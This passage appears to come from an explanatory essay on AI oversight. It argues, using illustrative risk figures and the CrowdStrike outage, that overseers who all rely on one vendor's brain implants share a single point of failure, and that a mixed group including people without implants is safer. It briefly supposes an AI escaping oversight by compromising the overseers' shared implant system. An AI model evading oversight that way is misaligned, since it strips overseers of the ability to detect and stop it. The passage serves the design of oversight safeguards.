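| Five with implants, no shared faults | 0.001% |
| Five with one vendor's implants | 2% |
| Fifty with one vendor's implants | 2% |
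| Five with one vendor's implants and one person without | 0.6% |

With these invented numbers, one mediocre overseer without an implant adds more safety than 45 good ones who all use the same system. The result holds for any numbers as long as the shared fault is the main danger and can't affect the extra person.

In July 2024, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours. A faulty update to a popular implant could reach every overseer who used it just as quickly, and it might distort their judgement without a failure as obvious as a crash. If all the overseers used the same implant, an AI trying to escape oversight would also have only one system to compromise.

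Using several vendors would help, but less than it seems to, because two rival implants might contain the same compromised part or run on the same AI model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that future brain interfaces will contain chips and designs from many outside suppliers, and that a single compromised part could steal data or bias the results in ways that are hard to detect.

People without implants would not have these faults, and they could do jobs that don't require keeping up with the AI. They could control the stop button, investigate a random sample of decisions at their own pace, and approve the few actions that nobody could undo. They could also watch their colleagues with implants for changes of character, as the family of the man with the gambling problem did. They would need their own sources of information, because anyone who relied on a colleague with an implant to explain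 what the AI was doing would inherit that colleague's mistakes.

A mixed group would also need a rule for disagreements. If any member can stop the AI, the group misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms, and the slower members will raise many of these because they don't understand what they are looking at. A company in a hurry would be tempted to let the majority overrule them. A mixed group helps only while people without implants can still recognise some of the dangers. If AI advanced until they missed 95% of dangers instead of 30%, the risk in the example would rise from 0.6% to 1.9%, almost as high as without them.
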